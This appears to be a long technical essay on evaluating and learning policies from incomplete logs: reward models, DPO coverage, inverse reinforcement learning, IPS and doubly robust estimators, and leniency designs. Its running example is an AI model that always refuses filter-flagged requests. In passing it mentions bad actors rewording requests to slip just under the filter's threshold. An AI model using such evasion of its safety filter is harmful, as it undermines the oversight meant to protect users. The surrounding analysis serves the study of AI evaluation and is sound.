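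A few comparisons across the pairs may not be enough to measure the strength of a preference. If ten people choose between full instructions and the polite refusal, and all ten choose the refusal, their choices are good evidence that people prefer it but put no upper limit on how much. Increasing the estimated gap in utility always improves the fit. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) gives the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. A unique and finite best fit exists if and only if every answer can be reached from every other by following arrows from winners to losers. Here no arrow leads from a compliant answer to a refusal. Developers can still get a finite number by penalising large utilities, but Li and Xu warn that the strength of the penalty then largely determines the size of the estimate.

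### What the network fills in

A reward model computes utilities from features of the text rather than storing a separate utility for each answer, so comparing some answers affects its scores for others. Li and Xu prove that shared features can identify all the utilities even when the comparison graph is disconnected. In their example, four options have two yes-or-no features, with weights w₁ and w₂. Comparing the option that has neither feature with the one that has both reveals w₁ + w₂, and comparing the option that has only the first feature with the one that has only the second reveals w₂ − w₁. These two values determine both weights and therefore every utility, even though no one compares an option from one pair with an option from the other.

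This doesn't work for the refusals. Suppose the two features are whether the answer complies and how polite it is. Compliance is 0 for both refusals and 1 for both compliant answers, so it cancels in every comparison, and its weight doesn't affect any predicted choice. Li and Xu's condition for identification fails whenever some combination of features is constant within each piece of the graph, as compliance is here. The weight on compliance then depends on how the developers initialised the network and on any penalty they put on large weights.

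A real reward model would also have been trained on other prompts. If people comparing answers to ordinary requests usually preferred compliance to refusal, the model might score compliance highly on flagged requests too. But as with the 0.7 in the assistant's log, a score learned from ordinary requests may not apply to flagged ones.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a more hopeful example of generalisation. Three answers lie on a line in feature space, with the second halfway between the first and the third. If people prefer the second to the first, a linear model rates the third higher still, by the same margin. Training can then raise the probability of the third answer even though it is not in the data. With flagged requests, though, people might prefer a refusal that adds some general safety information to a bare refusal, and the same extrapolation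 could lead a model to rate full instructions higher still.

### Coverage when the preferences are fixed

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. It treats the policy π as the optimum of the penalised objective, which implies a reward of β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. DPO uses this reward as the utility in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π until the formula fits the recorded choices.

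Song and colleagues compare DPO with methods that fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning on samples from the current policy. When the reference policy also produced the responses that people compared, they measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). *Global coverage* requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage, while local coverage is enough to guarantee the performance of the reinforcement learning methods if the reward model's outputs are bounded.

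Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference policy never produces the third. Suppose the reference gives the other two probability ½ each, both have a true reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The ideal policy is then the reference. Another policy gives the first two responses 45.2 percent each and the third 9.5 percent. Its implicit reward for each of the first two is −0.01, close to the true value of 0. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between these two rewards, which is 0 as it should be, so the loss is as low as for the ideal policy. Yet this policy produces the third response, which nobody has compared with anything, nearly a tenth of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it samples from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to whatever it samples.

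Sampling from the current policy also helped in practice. Song and colleagues added such samples to DPO only to compute the KL penalty, which required no new human labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49.

Local coverage may be hardly any easier to achieve than global coverage when an action is extremely rare but possible. With either, the bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to C√ε, where C is the coverage constant and ε is the reward's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. If the reference takes an action one time in a million, a policy that always takes it is a million times as likely to do so, and its KL divergence from the reference is 13.8. With rewards bounded by 1 and β at 0.1, the theorem must cover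 policies with divergences up to 20. That includes this policy, so the local constant is also a million. Even with β at 1, where the divergence limit is 2, a policy could take the rare action about 18 percent of the time, for a ratio of about 180,000. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large.

In this analysis, "online" methods sample new responses but don't collect new human judgments. They can detect that the policy has begun to comply with flagged requests, but they must still use the old reward model to estimate the value of complying.

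### Collecting new comparisons during training

Developers can also ask for new judgments as the policy changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and updates the policy. They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, that the policy's logits are linear in known features, and that the ideal policy has this form. To estimate the policy's parameters to within ε, a method restricted to the original policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where C again measures coverage. The repeated version needs the larger of R²/ε² and C ln(R/ε), where R limits the size of the parameters. If C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, the restricted method needs about a million comparisons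 and the repeated version about 39,000, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

The saving comes from each update making the next batch of responses more informative, but the first batch needs about C comparisons either way. C can be as large as the highest ratio of an action's probability under the ideal policy to its probability under the original policy. For an action the original policy takes one time in a million, the saving might therefore start only after a million comparisons. Kim and colleagues' other algorithm avoids this by drawing half the responses from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to cover every direction in feature space. With d features, it needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons in each of two rounds, regardless of C.

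The simpler, repeated version was also tested on an 8-billion-parameter chat model, with a reward model in place of human judges. After three rounds, the trained model had a win rate of 45.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Ordinary DPO reached 41.3 percent, and the original model 32.0 percent.

Choosing which responses to compare can save many more labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen responses to each prompt from a 9-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair people would prefer, and the algorithm selected the pair for which the predictions varied most. For a question about a passage's sentiment, it would select the pair "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." With fewer than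 20,000 labels, this method matched the performance of a conventional one that used 200,000. The projected thousandfold saving at a million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves. The experiments simulated human choices with a larger reward model trained on choices made by people.

This approach could work very well for an assistant that complies with flagged requests 2.2 percent of the time. Two random responses would be one refusal and one compliant answer only 4 percent of the time, but sixteen would include at least one compliant answer 30 percent of the time, and the networks would probably disagree about that answer. If the assistant complied one time in a million, only about 16 prompts in a million would produce a compliant answer to ask about. For the rest, the algorithm would pick the most informative pair of refusals.

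*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the training objective for comparisons unlike those already collected. It measures performance by *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. If the reward is linear in d known features and belongs to a finite set of candidates, regret grows no faster than about d√T times a factor exponential in the size of the reward's parameters. A second bound, for tasks whose comparisons vary in every direction, can't be smaller apart from constants and logarithms, though the paper presents it as an improvement. This is because the feature vectors have length at most 1, which limits the variation in the least-covered direction to 1/d.

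The gains were modest. After three rounds, the method had a win rate of 41.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.1 percent for the best earlier exploration method and 36.1 percent for repeated DPO. On prompts like those in training, the win rates were 74.1, 73.2 and 72.5 percent, respectively. The practical version computes its bonus only for responses the policy has already sampled, so it can encourage a rare response once it has appeared but does little to encourage it before then.

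Exploration can even keep a good action out of the data. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for VPO, an earlier optimistic algorithm that favours reward estimates implying large gains over a fixed baseline. In their example there are three answers. Answer 0 has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The policy starts by choosing among them at random, so there is a 4 in 9 chance that the first pair leaves out answer 0. The data then don't show how the other two compare with answer 0, and VPO optimistically gives at least one of them the maximum reward and answer 0 the minimum. It keeps comparing answers 1 and 2 with each other, which reveals nothing about answer 0 and leaves the comparison graph disconnected. If the maximum reward is 1 and β is 0.1, the probability of answer 0 falls below one in 22,000. With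 a probability of at least 16 percent, VPO won't sample it for about 11,000 rounds, and the policy will fall short by at least ½ from the second round on.

Always comparing new answers with the original model's answers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If the original model usually gives a bad answer, a good answer and a slightly better one will both beat it nearly every time, so the results won't show which is better. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or about T^0.52 when β is 0.1, times a factor that is polynomial in the number of answers and the maximum reward. If the reference policy favours a worse answer over a much better one by a million to one, the bound grows by a factor of only about 4. However, the proof covers only a single prompt with a finite list of answers, and the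 algorithm calculates the new probability of every answer exactly, so it can make an answer more likely without having sampled it. A language model can't list all its possible answers, and usually has to sample one before training can reinforce it.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour, without comparisons. It usually assumes that the behaviour is optimal. Under that assumption, if an assistant always refuses flagged requests, complying with them can't be better than refusing.

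Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated this condition precisely in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2000. They label the actions so that the agent takes action a* in every state. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, and P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other after action a. γ is the discount, as in Q-learning, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R is the sum R + γP_a*R + γ²P_a*²R and so on, which is the value of each state if the agent keeps taking a*. Multiplying this by P_a* gives the expected value of the next state after the usual action a*, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value after the other action a. The inequality requires the next state after a* to be at least as good, on average, as the next state after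 a. The current state's reward is the same for both actions, so it drops out.

Suppose an optimal assistant always refuses a flagged request. Refusing leads to a state worth 0.5, and complying leads to a state that the assistant never otherwise reaches. That second state can be worth at most 0.5, but it could be worth 0.4, 0 or −1,000, because making an action worse never gives an optimal agent a reason to take it. Behaviour therefore sets an upper limit on the value of the untaken action but no lower limit. The reviewers' scale does rule out values below 0, and the figure of 0.5 also comes from the reviewers. From the refusals alone, we can infer only that complying is worth no more than refusing.

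The inequality also uses P_a for the untaken action, so the observer must already know what complying leads to. Refusals don't provide that information. At best, the method infers how good the consequences are once the observer knows them.

Ng and Russell recognised that many reward functions satisfy the inequality, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. They suggested choosing among them by preferring small rewards and a wide margin between the value of the observed action and that of the next best. Preferring a wide margin tends to lower the value assigned to the untaken action. As with pessimistic value estimates, that low value would then result from the method's design rather than from evidence that the action is harmful.

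*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2023) shows how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. Optimal behaviour can't distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions optimal. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent reveals more, because it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), so worse actions are rarer but never impossible. Its behaviour still can't distinguish between reward functions that differ by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for any function Φ. For a single decision that ends the episode, this adds the same constant to every answer's reward, which also leaves the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged. Behaviour also can't reveal how an action's average reward divides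 among its possible outcomes. If complying is equally likely to help or to cause harm, a reward of 1 for helping and 0 for causing harm produces the same behaviour as a reward of 0.5 for each.

If the assistant were Boltzmann-rational with a known temperature of 0.05, its 2,000 refusals would put a much tighter upper limit on the value of complying than the inequality alone does. With 95 percent confidence, the chance of complying is below about 0.15 percent, so refusing is worth at least 0.05 × ln 667, or about 0.33, more than complying. Complying would then be worth at most about 0.17. There is still no lower limit, because even a huge gap in value would produce 2,000 refusals. The upper limit also depends heavily on the temperature, which an observer can't determine from the refusals alone.

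### When avoidance is an accident

Both upper limits depend on the agent avoiding the action because it is worse. In Li and Yan's example, an unlucky first draw leads VPO's policy to almost never choose answer 0 after a few thousand rounds. Someone who assumed that the policy was optimal would conclude that answer 0 was worth no more than the others, but it is the best of the three by a full point. An assistant's refusals can be misleading in the same way if it never happened to comply during training.

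The assumption can also fail when nothing has gone wrong in training. If a separate filter blocks compliant answers, the assistant has no choice to make, so its refusals are not evidence about its reward. An assistant might also be optimal for a reward that differs from the reviewers' scores. If its developers had penalised any answer that could embarrass the company, for instance, its refusals would be evidence about embarrassment rather than about benefit and harm to users.

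Training records could justify the assumption if they show that the assistant used to comply and got lower scores when it did. But an observer with those scores could estimate the value of complying directly and would hardly need the inequality.

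## Estimating outcomes from logs, with refused requests as the case

The assistant's log contains 10,000 scores, but none for complying with a flagged request. Standard methods still produce an estimate from this log for the policy of always complying. The estimates range from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on what each method substitutes for the 2,000 missing scores.

### Reweighting the logged scores

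*Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) gives each logged reward r_i a weight w_i, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's:

w_i = π(a_i|x_i) / π₀(a_i|x_i)

The estimate is the average of the weighted rewards over all n records:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i

With full support, the IPS estimate is correct on average. The assistant complied with about 4,000 of the ordinary requests. Always complying would double that number, so each of these answers has a weight of 1/½ = 2. Every refusal has a weight of 0, because the target policy never refuses. The expected IPS estimate is therefore 4,000 × 2 × 0.7 / 10,000 = 0.56.

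All of the 0.56 comes from ordinary requests, which make up 0.8 of the total and have an average score of 0.7. If complying with flagged requests has an average score of m, the true value of always complying is 0.56 + 0.2m. The IPS estimate is right only if m is 0, because flagged requests count towards n but add nothing to the sum.

The reviewers could just as well have subtracted 1 from every score, giving a scale from −1 to 0. Compliant answers to ordinary requests would then average −0.3, and IPS would give −0.24, which is 0.76 on the original scale. IPS still counts a missing outcome as 0, which is now the best possible score instead of the worst.

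*Self-normalised* IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V_SN = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i

The weights add up to 8,000, so the estimate is 5,600/8,000, or 0.7, on either scale. Dividing by the total weight solves the scale problem by assigning flagged requests the same average outcome as ordinary ones.

The average weight can reveal missing choices even to an analyst who doesn't know about the filter. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims prove that its expected value, plus the share of the target policy's choices that the logging policy never makes, equals 1. An average of 0.8 therefore indicates that a fifth of the choices are missing. With 10,000 records, and a probability of at least ½ for every action the logging policy can take, they guarantee that this estimate is within 0.03 of the truth about 98 percent of the time. But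 the average weight can't distinguish a structural violation from an extreme practical one. If the assistant complied with one flagged request in a million, the expected value would be 1, but nearly every log of this size would still have an average weight of about 0.8.

Under milder practical violations, IPS is right on average, but its estimates vary widely from log to log. Suppose the assistant complied with one flagged request in a thousand, and these answers scored 0.5, so that always complying is worth 0.66. Each such answer has a weight of 1,000 and adds 0.05 to the estimate. A log with none of them gives an estimate of 0.56, and a log with four gives 0.76. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) points out that high variance is an appropriate signal here, because the data contain little information about the policy being evaluated.

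### Modelling the missing scores

*Outcome modelling*, also called the direct method, avoids weights altogether. The analyst fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of action a in context x, and averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, write this as

V_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) r̂(x_i, a)

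The model returns a number for every action, whether or not the log contains it. Suppose the filter gives requests suspicion scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.8. Among ordinary requests, complying scores 0.9 when suspicion is 0 and falls steadily to 0.5 when suspicion is 0.8, which averages 0.7 as before. Refusing scores 0.5 throughout. A straight line fitted to the compliant answers keeps falling past the cut-off and averages 0.45 on flagged requests, so the estimate for always complying is 0.65. Another model might follow the same line up to 0.8 and then drop to 0.1, which would fit the log equally well but give an estimate of 0.58.

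Bonvini and colleagues say that regression of this kind "merely trades high variance for high bias". The estimate looks stable across samples because the same model makes the same prediction each time. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) describes how that prediction can be wrong even when the log has some data. If one action appears a million times and another a hundred times, a model that must trade off its errors will fit the common action well at the expense of the rare one. A policy that picks the action with the highest prediction may then pick the rare one because the model overestimates its value.

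The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the outcome model and uses the weights to correct it:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/n) Σ w_i [r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)]

With full support, the doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the logging probabilities are right. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for every compliant answer. On ordinary requests, the logged compliant answers average 0.7, so the correction adds the missing 0.1. On flagged requests, every logged action is a refusal with a weight of 0, so nothing corrects the 0.6. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68. We know the logging probabilities exactly, which would normally correct for a bad model, but they don't help with an action that has no records.

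| Method | Score it implies for complying with flagged requests | Estimate for always complying |
|---|---|---|
| IPS, scores from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| IPS, scores from −1 to 0, shifted back | 1 | 0.76 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Outcome model, straight line | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Outcome model, sudden drop | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Doubly robust, model predicting 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

None of the middle column is evidence about flagged requests. An average of 0.1 or 0.9 for complying with them would leave every figure in the table unchanged, although the true value of always complying would be 0.58 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. (The two IPS figures do at least mark the worst and best cases.)

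*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) names safety constraints as a common cause of such gaps and proposes a way around them. The method calculates the weights from an earlier context, such as the user's previous request, instead of the current one. After a request about cooking, for example, a user might send either an ordinary request or a flagged one, so the assistant sometimes complies and sometimes refuses. Complying therefore has a positive probability given the earlier request, and the weights can be calculated.

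But every compliant answer in the log answers an ordinary request. Tamano's proof that the method is unbiased assumes that, once the earlier context and the action are fixed, the outcome model's error is unrelated to the current context. Here, the model must misjudge compliance by the same amount on flagged requests as on ordinary ones. If the model predicts 0.6 and the previous request doesn't help predict the next, the method adds 0.1 for every request and estimates 0.7. That might be right for flagged requests, but the log can't be used to check it.

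### Choosing a policy from an incomplete log

Developers often use these estimates to choose a policy, so a gap in the log can change their decision. Suppose they are choosing between a policy that always complies and a cautious one that complies with ordinary requests and refuses flagged ones. Reviewers could score outcomes from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, two scales that differ only in where they put zero. The log fully covers the cautious policy, and IPS estimates its value at 0.66 with either scale, after converting all estimates to the 0-to-1 scale. For always complying, the estimate is 0.56 with the first scale and 0.76 with the second, so the cautious policy ranks higher with the first and lower with the second.

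Sachdeva and colleagues give the bias of IPS as a formula. For a target policy π, it is

−E[Σ π(y|x) δ(x, y)]

where the sum covers the actions y that the logging policy never takes in context x, and δ(x, y) is the average reward of action y there. For always complying this is −0.2m. They call the average probability that a policy gives to such actions its *support divergence* from the logging policy. Always complying has a support divergence of 0.2.

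They also prove a worst-case theorem for any algorithm that picks the policy with the highest IPS estimate from a set that includes the logging policy. For some rewards, even with unlimited data, the algorithm can pick a policy that falls short of the best one by the full range of the rewards times the largest support divergence in the set. With rewards from 0 to 1, the construction gives every logged action a reward of 0 and every unlogged action a reward of 1. Every policy's IPS estimate is then 0, so the algorithm may return the logging policy, which is the worst in the set.

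When rewards range from −1 to 0, IPS can favor a policy because it chooses actions missing from the logs. In one illustration, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unlogged actions 60 percent of the time and they all earn −1, IPS omits their −0.6 contribution and estimates the policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. *Restricting the actions* means setting the probability of every unlogged action to zero and rescaling the rest. In the running example, this turns the policy of always complying into the cautious policy, so the estimate is for the wrong policy. *Extrapolating the rewards* means filling the gaps with either the lowest possible reward or a regression model's predictions. *Restricting the policies* means considering only policies whose support divergence is below some limit. A limit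 of 0.05 would allow a policy to comply with up to a quarter of flagged requests. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the estimate of that policy's value could be wrong by at most 0.05, apart from sampling error.

To test these methods, they turned two datasets into logs. One was CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes. An action was a guess at the class, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. The other was a table of credit-card transactions, with some columns used as the context and eight others as the rewards of eight actions. They created gaps in the logs by setting every logging probability below 0.01 to zero. Since they knew the reward of every action, they could measure each learned policy's true performance.

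Plain IPS did worse as the gaps grew, and much worse still when the rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one, and extra data helped it least. Filling the gaps by regression usually beat filling them with the lowest reward. The doubly robust method and policy restriction both did well on both datasets, but the doubly robust method did worse when the regression had fewer input features. Policy restriction was unaffected because it uses no regression, so it is the recommended method.

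In practice, policy restriction amounts to adding a tunable constant to every reward before applying IPS. Tuning it lets us choose how attractive unlogged actions look, instead of leaving that to the arbitrary zero that flipped the decision about flagged requests.

When the log lacked 81 percent of the actions, the best version of policy restriction still classified about 85 percent of the pictures correctly. But nine of the ten possible labels for a picture are wrong, so most of the missing actions were probably bad ones. A network that has learnt to recognise ships in some pictures can also recognise them in others. It is not known whether most of the actions missing for flagged requests are bad too, or whether what a network learns from some requests applies to others.

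### Making an action slightly more likely

Analysts can also ask a question that the log is able to answer. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, asks what would happen if everyone became somewhat more likely to take an action, rather than if everyone took it. An *incremental intervention* multiplies the odds of the action by a chosen number δ. If the current probability is p, the new one is

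q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

With δ at 1.5, a probability of 25 percent becomes 33 percent, and 1 percent becomes about 1.5 percent. Bonvini and colleagues give the example of health services for people on probation. Courts require some of these people to attend, so nobody can observe what they would do without the services. A travel allowance that makes attendance a little more likely for everyone else is a realistic policy, and the records can support an estimate of its effect.

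This works without positivity because the formula leaves probabilities of zero and one unchanged. Doubling the assistant's odds of complying raises the probability from ½ to ⅔ on ordinary requests and leaves it at 0 on flagged ones, so the average score rises from 0.58 to about 0.61. As δ grows without limit, the score approaches 0.66, the value of the cautious policy. No value of δ makes the assistant comply with a flagged request. The optimum under a KL penalty behaves the same way, because it also multiplies the reference policy's odds by a finite number.

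Incremental interventions are more helpful when the probability of an action is small but positive. If the assistant complies with one flagged request in a thousand, evaluating a policy that always complies requires weights of 1,000. Evaluating a policy that doubles the odds of complying requires weights of no more than 2. The second estimate varies much less, but it applies to an assistant that complies with about two flagged requests in a thousand. Kennedy acknowledges that such effects are "more descriptive than prescriptive", since they show how outcomes change as an action becomes more common but seldom identify the best policy.

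### When one action leads to another

Everything so far treats each request as a separate decision. In a conversation, an early answer affects what the user asks next, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with each turn, so logs miss more of them. Even full randomisation then needs a lot of data. Kennedy calculates that a trial with ten successive yes-or-no treatments, each decided at random, needs nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99 percent chance of including every possible sequence at least once. There are 1,024 sequences, so IPS would give a patient who followed any particular one a weight of 1,024.

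When a policy never takes an action, the log also lacks everything that would have followed it. If the assistant always refuses a flagged request, the log contains no follow-up questions from users who got an answer. The analyst therefore has no data on complying twice, or on complying once and then refusing the follow-up. The second sequence is missing even though the assistant usually refuses, because it never received such a follow-up.

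The share of affected cases grows too. Suppose conversations have ten requests, and each request independently has a one-in-five chance of being suspicious enough to flag. Then 89 percent of conversations contain at least one flagged request, so a policy of always complying departs from the log in that share of conversations, compared with a fifth of single requests. The log doesn't record what would happen after the first departure.

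### Variation the log may already contain

Sometimes a log contains both actions even though no single policy randomised. Strehl and colleagues consider a company that shows one advertisement on one day and another the next. If both days bring the same number of visitors, and the visitors are alike, the combined log is equivalent to one from a single policy that chose each advertisement by tossing a coin. Their method estimates how often each action occurred in each context over the whole period and uses that frequency as the logging probability in IPS.

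A floor τ on the action frequencies limits the size of the weights. If the assistant complies with one flagged request in a thousand and τ is one in a hundred, each compliant answer gets a weight of 100 instead of 1,000, so the estimate includes only a tenth of the value of complying with flagged requests. When rewards can't be negative and the frequencies are accurate, the method can therefore underestimate a policy's value on average but not overestimate it. An action that never occurs in the logs contributes nothing, as in ordinary IPS.

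Langford and colleagues show that a log collected by rotating between policies can support estimates for a new policy that decides case by case which of the old ones to follow. The old policies may use the context, but the choice of which one to run must not depend on it.

Suppose the assistant's developers turned the filter off for a second week, and complying with the requests it would have flagged scored 0.3 on average. The estimate for always complying would be 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. This assumes that the requests were similar in both weeks. If a method of tricking the assistant spread online between them, the 0.3 would come from a more hostile group of users. Strehl and colleagues also assume that the policies do not depend on the data used to evaluate them. The developers would violate that assumption if they turned off the filter because the first week's log looked harmless.

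#### Similar cases on either side of a cut-off

Deterministic rules often treat nearly identical cases differently. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2022) use this to build an estimator in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*. For each case, they average an action's probability over all cases within a small distance, then let that distance shrink towards zero. At a cut-off, this average stays positive for the actions on both sides, even if the rule gives one of them zero probability. If each action's average reward changes smoothly across the cut-off, the log is enough to determine the average reward of both actions there.

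With the suspicion scores described above, complying is worth 0.5 just below the cut-off of 0.8. If its value changes continuously with the suspicion score, complying is also worth about 0.5 just above the cut-off, the same as refusing, so raising the cut-off to 0.81 would make little difference to the average score. This is evidence about flagged requests near the cut-off, but it depends on the requests just above and just below being alike. They will no longer be alike if people with bad intentions learn to reword their requests until they score 0.79.

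To evaluate policies that depart further from the old rule, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in reward between two actions is the same in every context. This assumption already fails among the ordinary requests in the example, where complying scores 0.4 higher than refusing when suspicion is 0 but no higher when it is 0.8. An analyst who still assumed a constant difference, and estimated it by averaging over the ordinary requests, would add 0.2 to the refusal score for flagged requests and again estimate 0.7 for complying with them.

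In a simulation with 50,000 cases and an entirely deterministic logging policy, the method had a typical error of about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a linear outcome model of the wrong form. However, the simulated rewards did have constant differences, which favoured the method.

They also applied it to Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to new customers who had not yet bought anything. The company's rule recommended a coupon for the 80 percent of customers with the highest predicted response. A simple comparison suggested that coupons reduced spending by 17 percent of the average. Among customers near the cut-off, the estimated effect was an increase of 35 to 92 percent, depending on how close to the cut-off customers had to be to be included. The company had evidently been sending coupons to people who were unlikely to spend much anyway.

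These estimates are rough. The narrowest group had 2,758 of the 89,486 customers, and its estimate of 35 percent had a standard error of 59 percentage points. Unless the coupon's effect is the same for every customer, the results apply only to customers at the cut-off. They support offering coupons to slightly more people, but not necessarily to everyone. Narita and colleagues estimate that this slight expansion would be profitable.

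#### Randomness from users

Even if a system never varies, its users do. Tanaka and colleagues use this to evaluate software that always shows items in the same order. Someone who sees a list of three products might click on any of them, so the log contains outcomes for all three. Their estimator replaces the probability of showing an ordering with the probability that a user clicks on an item:

weight = (probability of a click under the new policy) / (probability of a click under the logging policy)

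In the paper's toy example, the old policy puts one item last, where it gets a click 20 percent of the time. The new policy would raise that rate to 48 percent, so each logged click on the item has a weight of 2.4.

The estimator is unbiased under two conditions. Every item that users might click under the new policy must have some chance of being clicked under the old one, and what happens after a click must not depend on the other items in the list. In simulations, breaking the second condition increased the error only slightly. In a test on data from a video app, both policies were deterministic and displayed six of ten videos. Some videos that the new policy would show had never appeared under the old one, so the estimate was noticeably biased, though less than those from other methods.

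When the assistant refuses a request, the answer it withholds is more like a video that never appears than one at the bottom of the list, because users can't choose an answer they never see. If each refusal included a link to a general explanation, some users would follow it, and the log would contain outcomes for the explanation but still none for full instructions.

A system that produces language may also learn something from deterministic logs. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) reports that a translation system can improve from such logs, even though theory seems to require exploration. Feedback on one sentence can presumably help with another that shares some of its phrases. But refusals of flagged requests share few phrases with the answers they replaced.

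### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Banks and courts have long had a similar problem, called the *selective labels problem*. A bank learns whether someone will repay a loan only if it makes the loan, and a court learns how a defendant behaves on bail only if a judge grants it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) lists a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues among the earlier studies of this problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) stresses that it makes testing a new AI system awkward, since the data come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

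Hidden common causes are also a problem again when people make the decisions, since a judge may notice something in the courtroom that never enters the record. The 2026 paper's exact answers require that the record explain the selection and that every kind of case have a real chance of approval. The assistant's log explains the selection, but some kinds of request have no real chance of approval.

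De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when there are no unobserved factors. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. For an assistant, this could mean counting compliance as harmful wherever every human expert would refuse. That may be sensible, but it replaces a missing outcome with a judgement, and all the experts could be wrong.

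#### What a second decision-maker reveals

A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have held. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences between decision-makers to learn about outcomes that any one of them would have left unobserved, but it calls the conditions for an exact answer overly strong.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain the method with two patent examiners, one strict and one lenient. Companies with good scientists tend to win patents and would go on to invent more anyway, so comparing winners with losers exaggerates the benefit of a patent. If a coin toss assigns each application to an examiner, however, the two examiners receive similar applications. Any difference in the companies' later success must then come from the difference in how many patents the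 examiners grant. The estimated effect of a patent is

(average outcome, lenient − average outcome, strict) / (approval rate, lenient − approval rate, strict)

Versions of an AI model can play the role of examiners. Suppose developers assign users at random to three versions that refuse flagged requests at different rates:

| Version | Flagged requests it answers | Average score on all flagged requests |
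|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% | 0.50 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.53 |
| Lenient | 60% | 0.50 |

The middle version answers an additional 30 percent of all requests and scores 0.03 higher than the strict version, so complying with those requests beats refusing by an average of 0.03/0.3 = 0.1. The lenient version answers another 30 percent and scores 0.03 lower than the middle version, so complying with those requests is worse than refusing by an average of 0.1. Comparing only the strict and lenient versions would give an effect of zero and hide both results.

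Random assignment is often the first of the conditions to fail. If customers who pay more get the lenient version, or if users choose a version for themselves, the scores will reflect differences between users as well as between answers. Patent applications are assigned effectively at random only among examiners in the same specialist group at the same time. Similarly, a company would have to compare model versions within the same period and type of user.

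The version must also affect scores only through whether it complies. This will often be false, because a new version usually differs from the old one in many ways. If the middle version wrote more clearly and scored 0.03 higher on every flagged request, including those it refused, the formula would divide that 0.03 by the 0.3 difference in refusal rates, giving an estimated effect of 0.1 for compliance. Small differences in quality cause large errors when the refusal rates are close.

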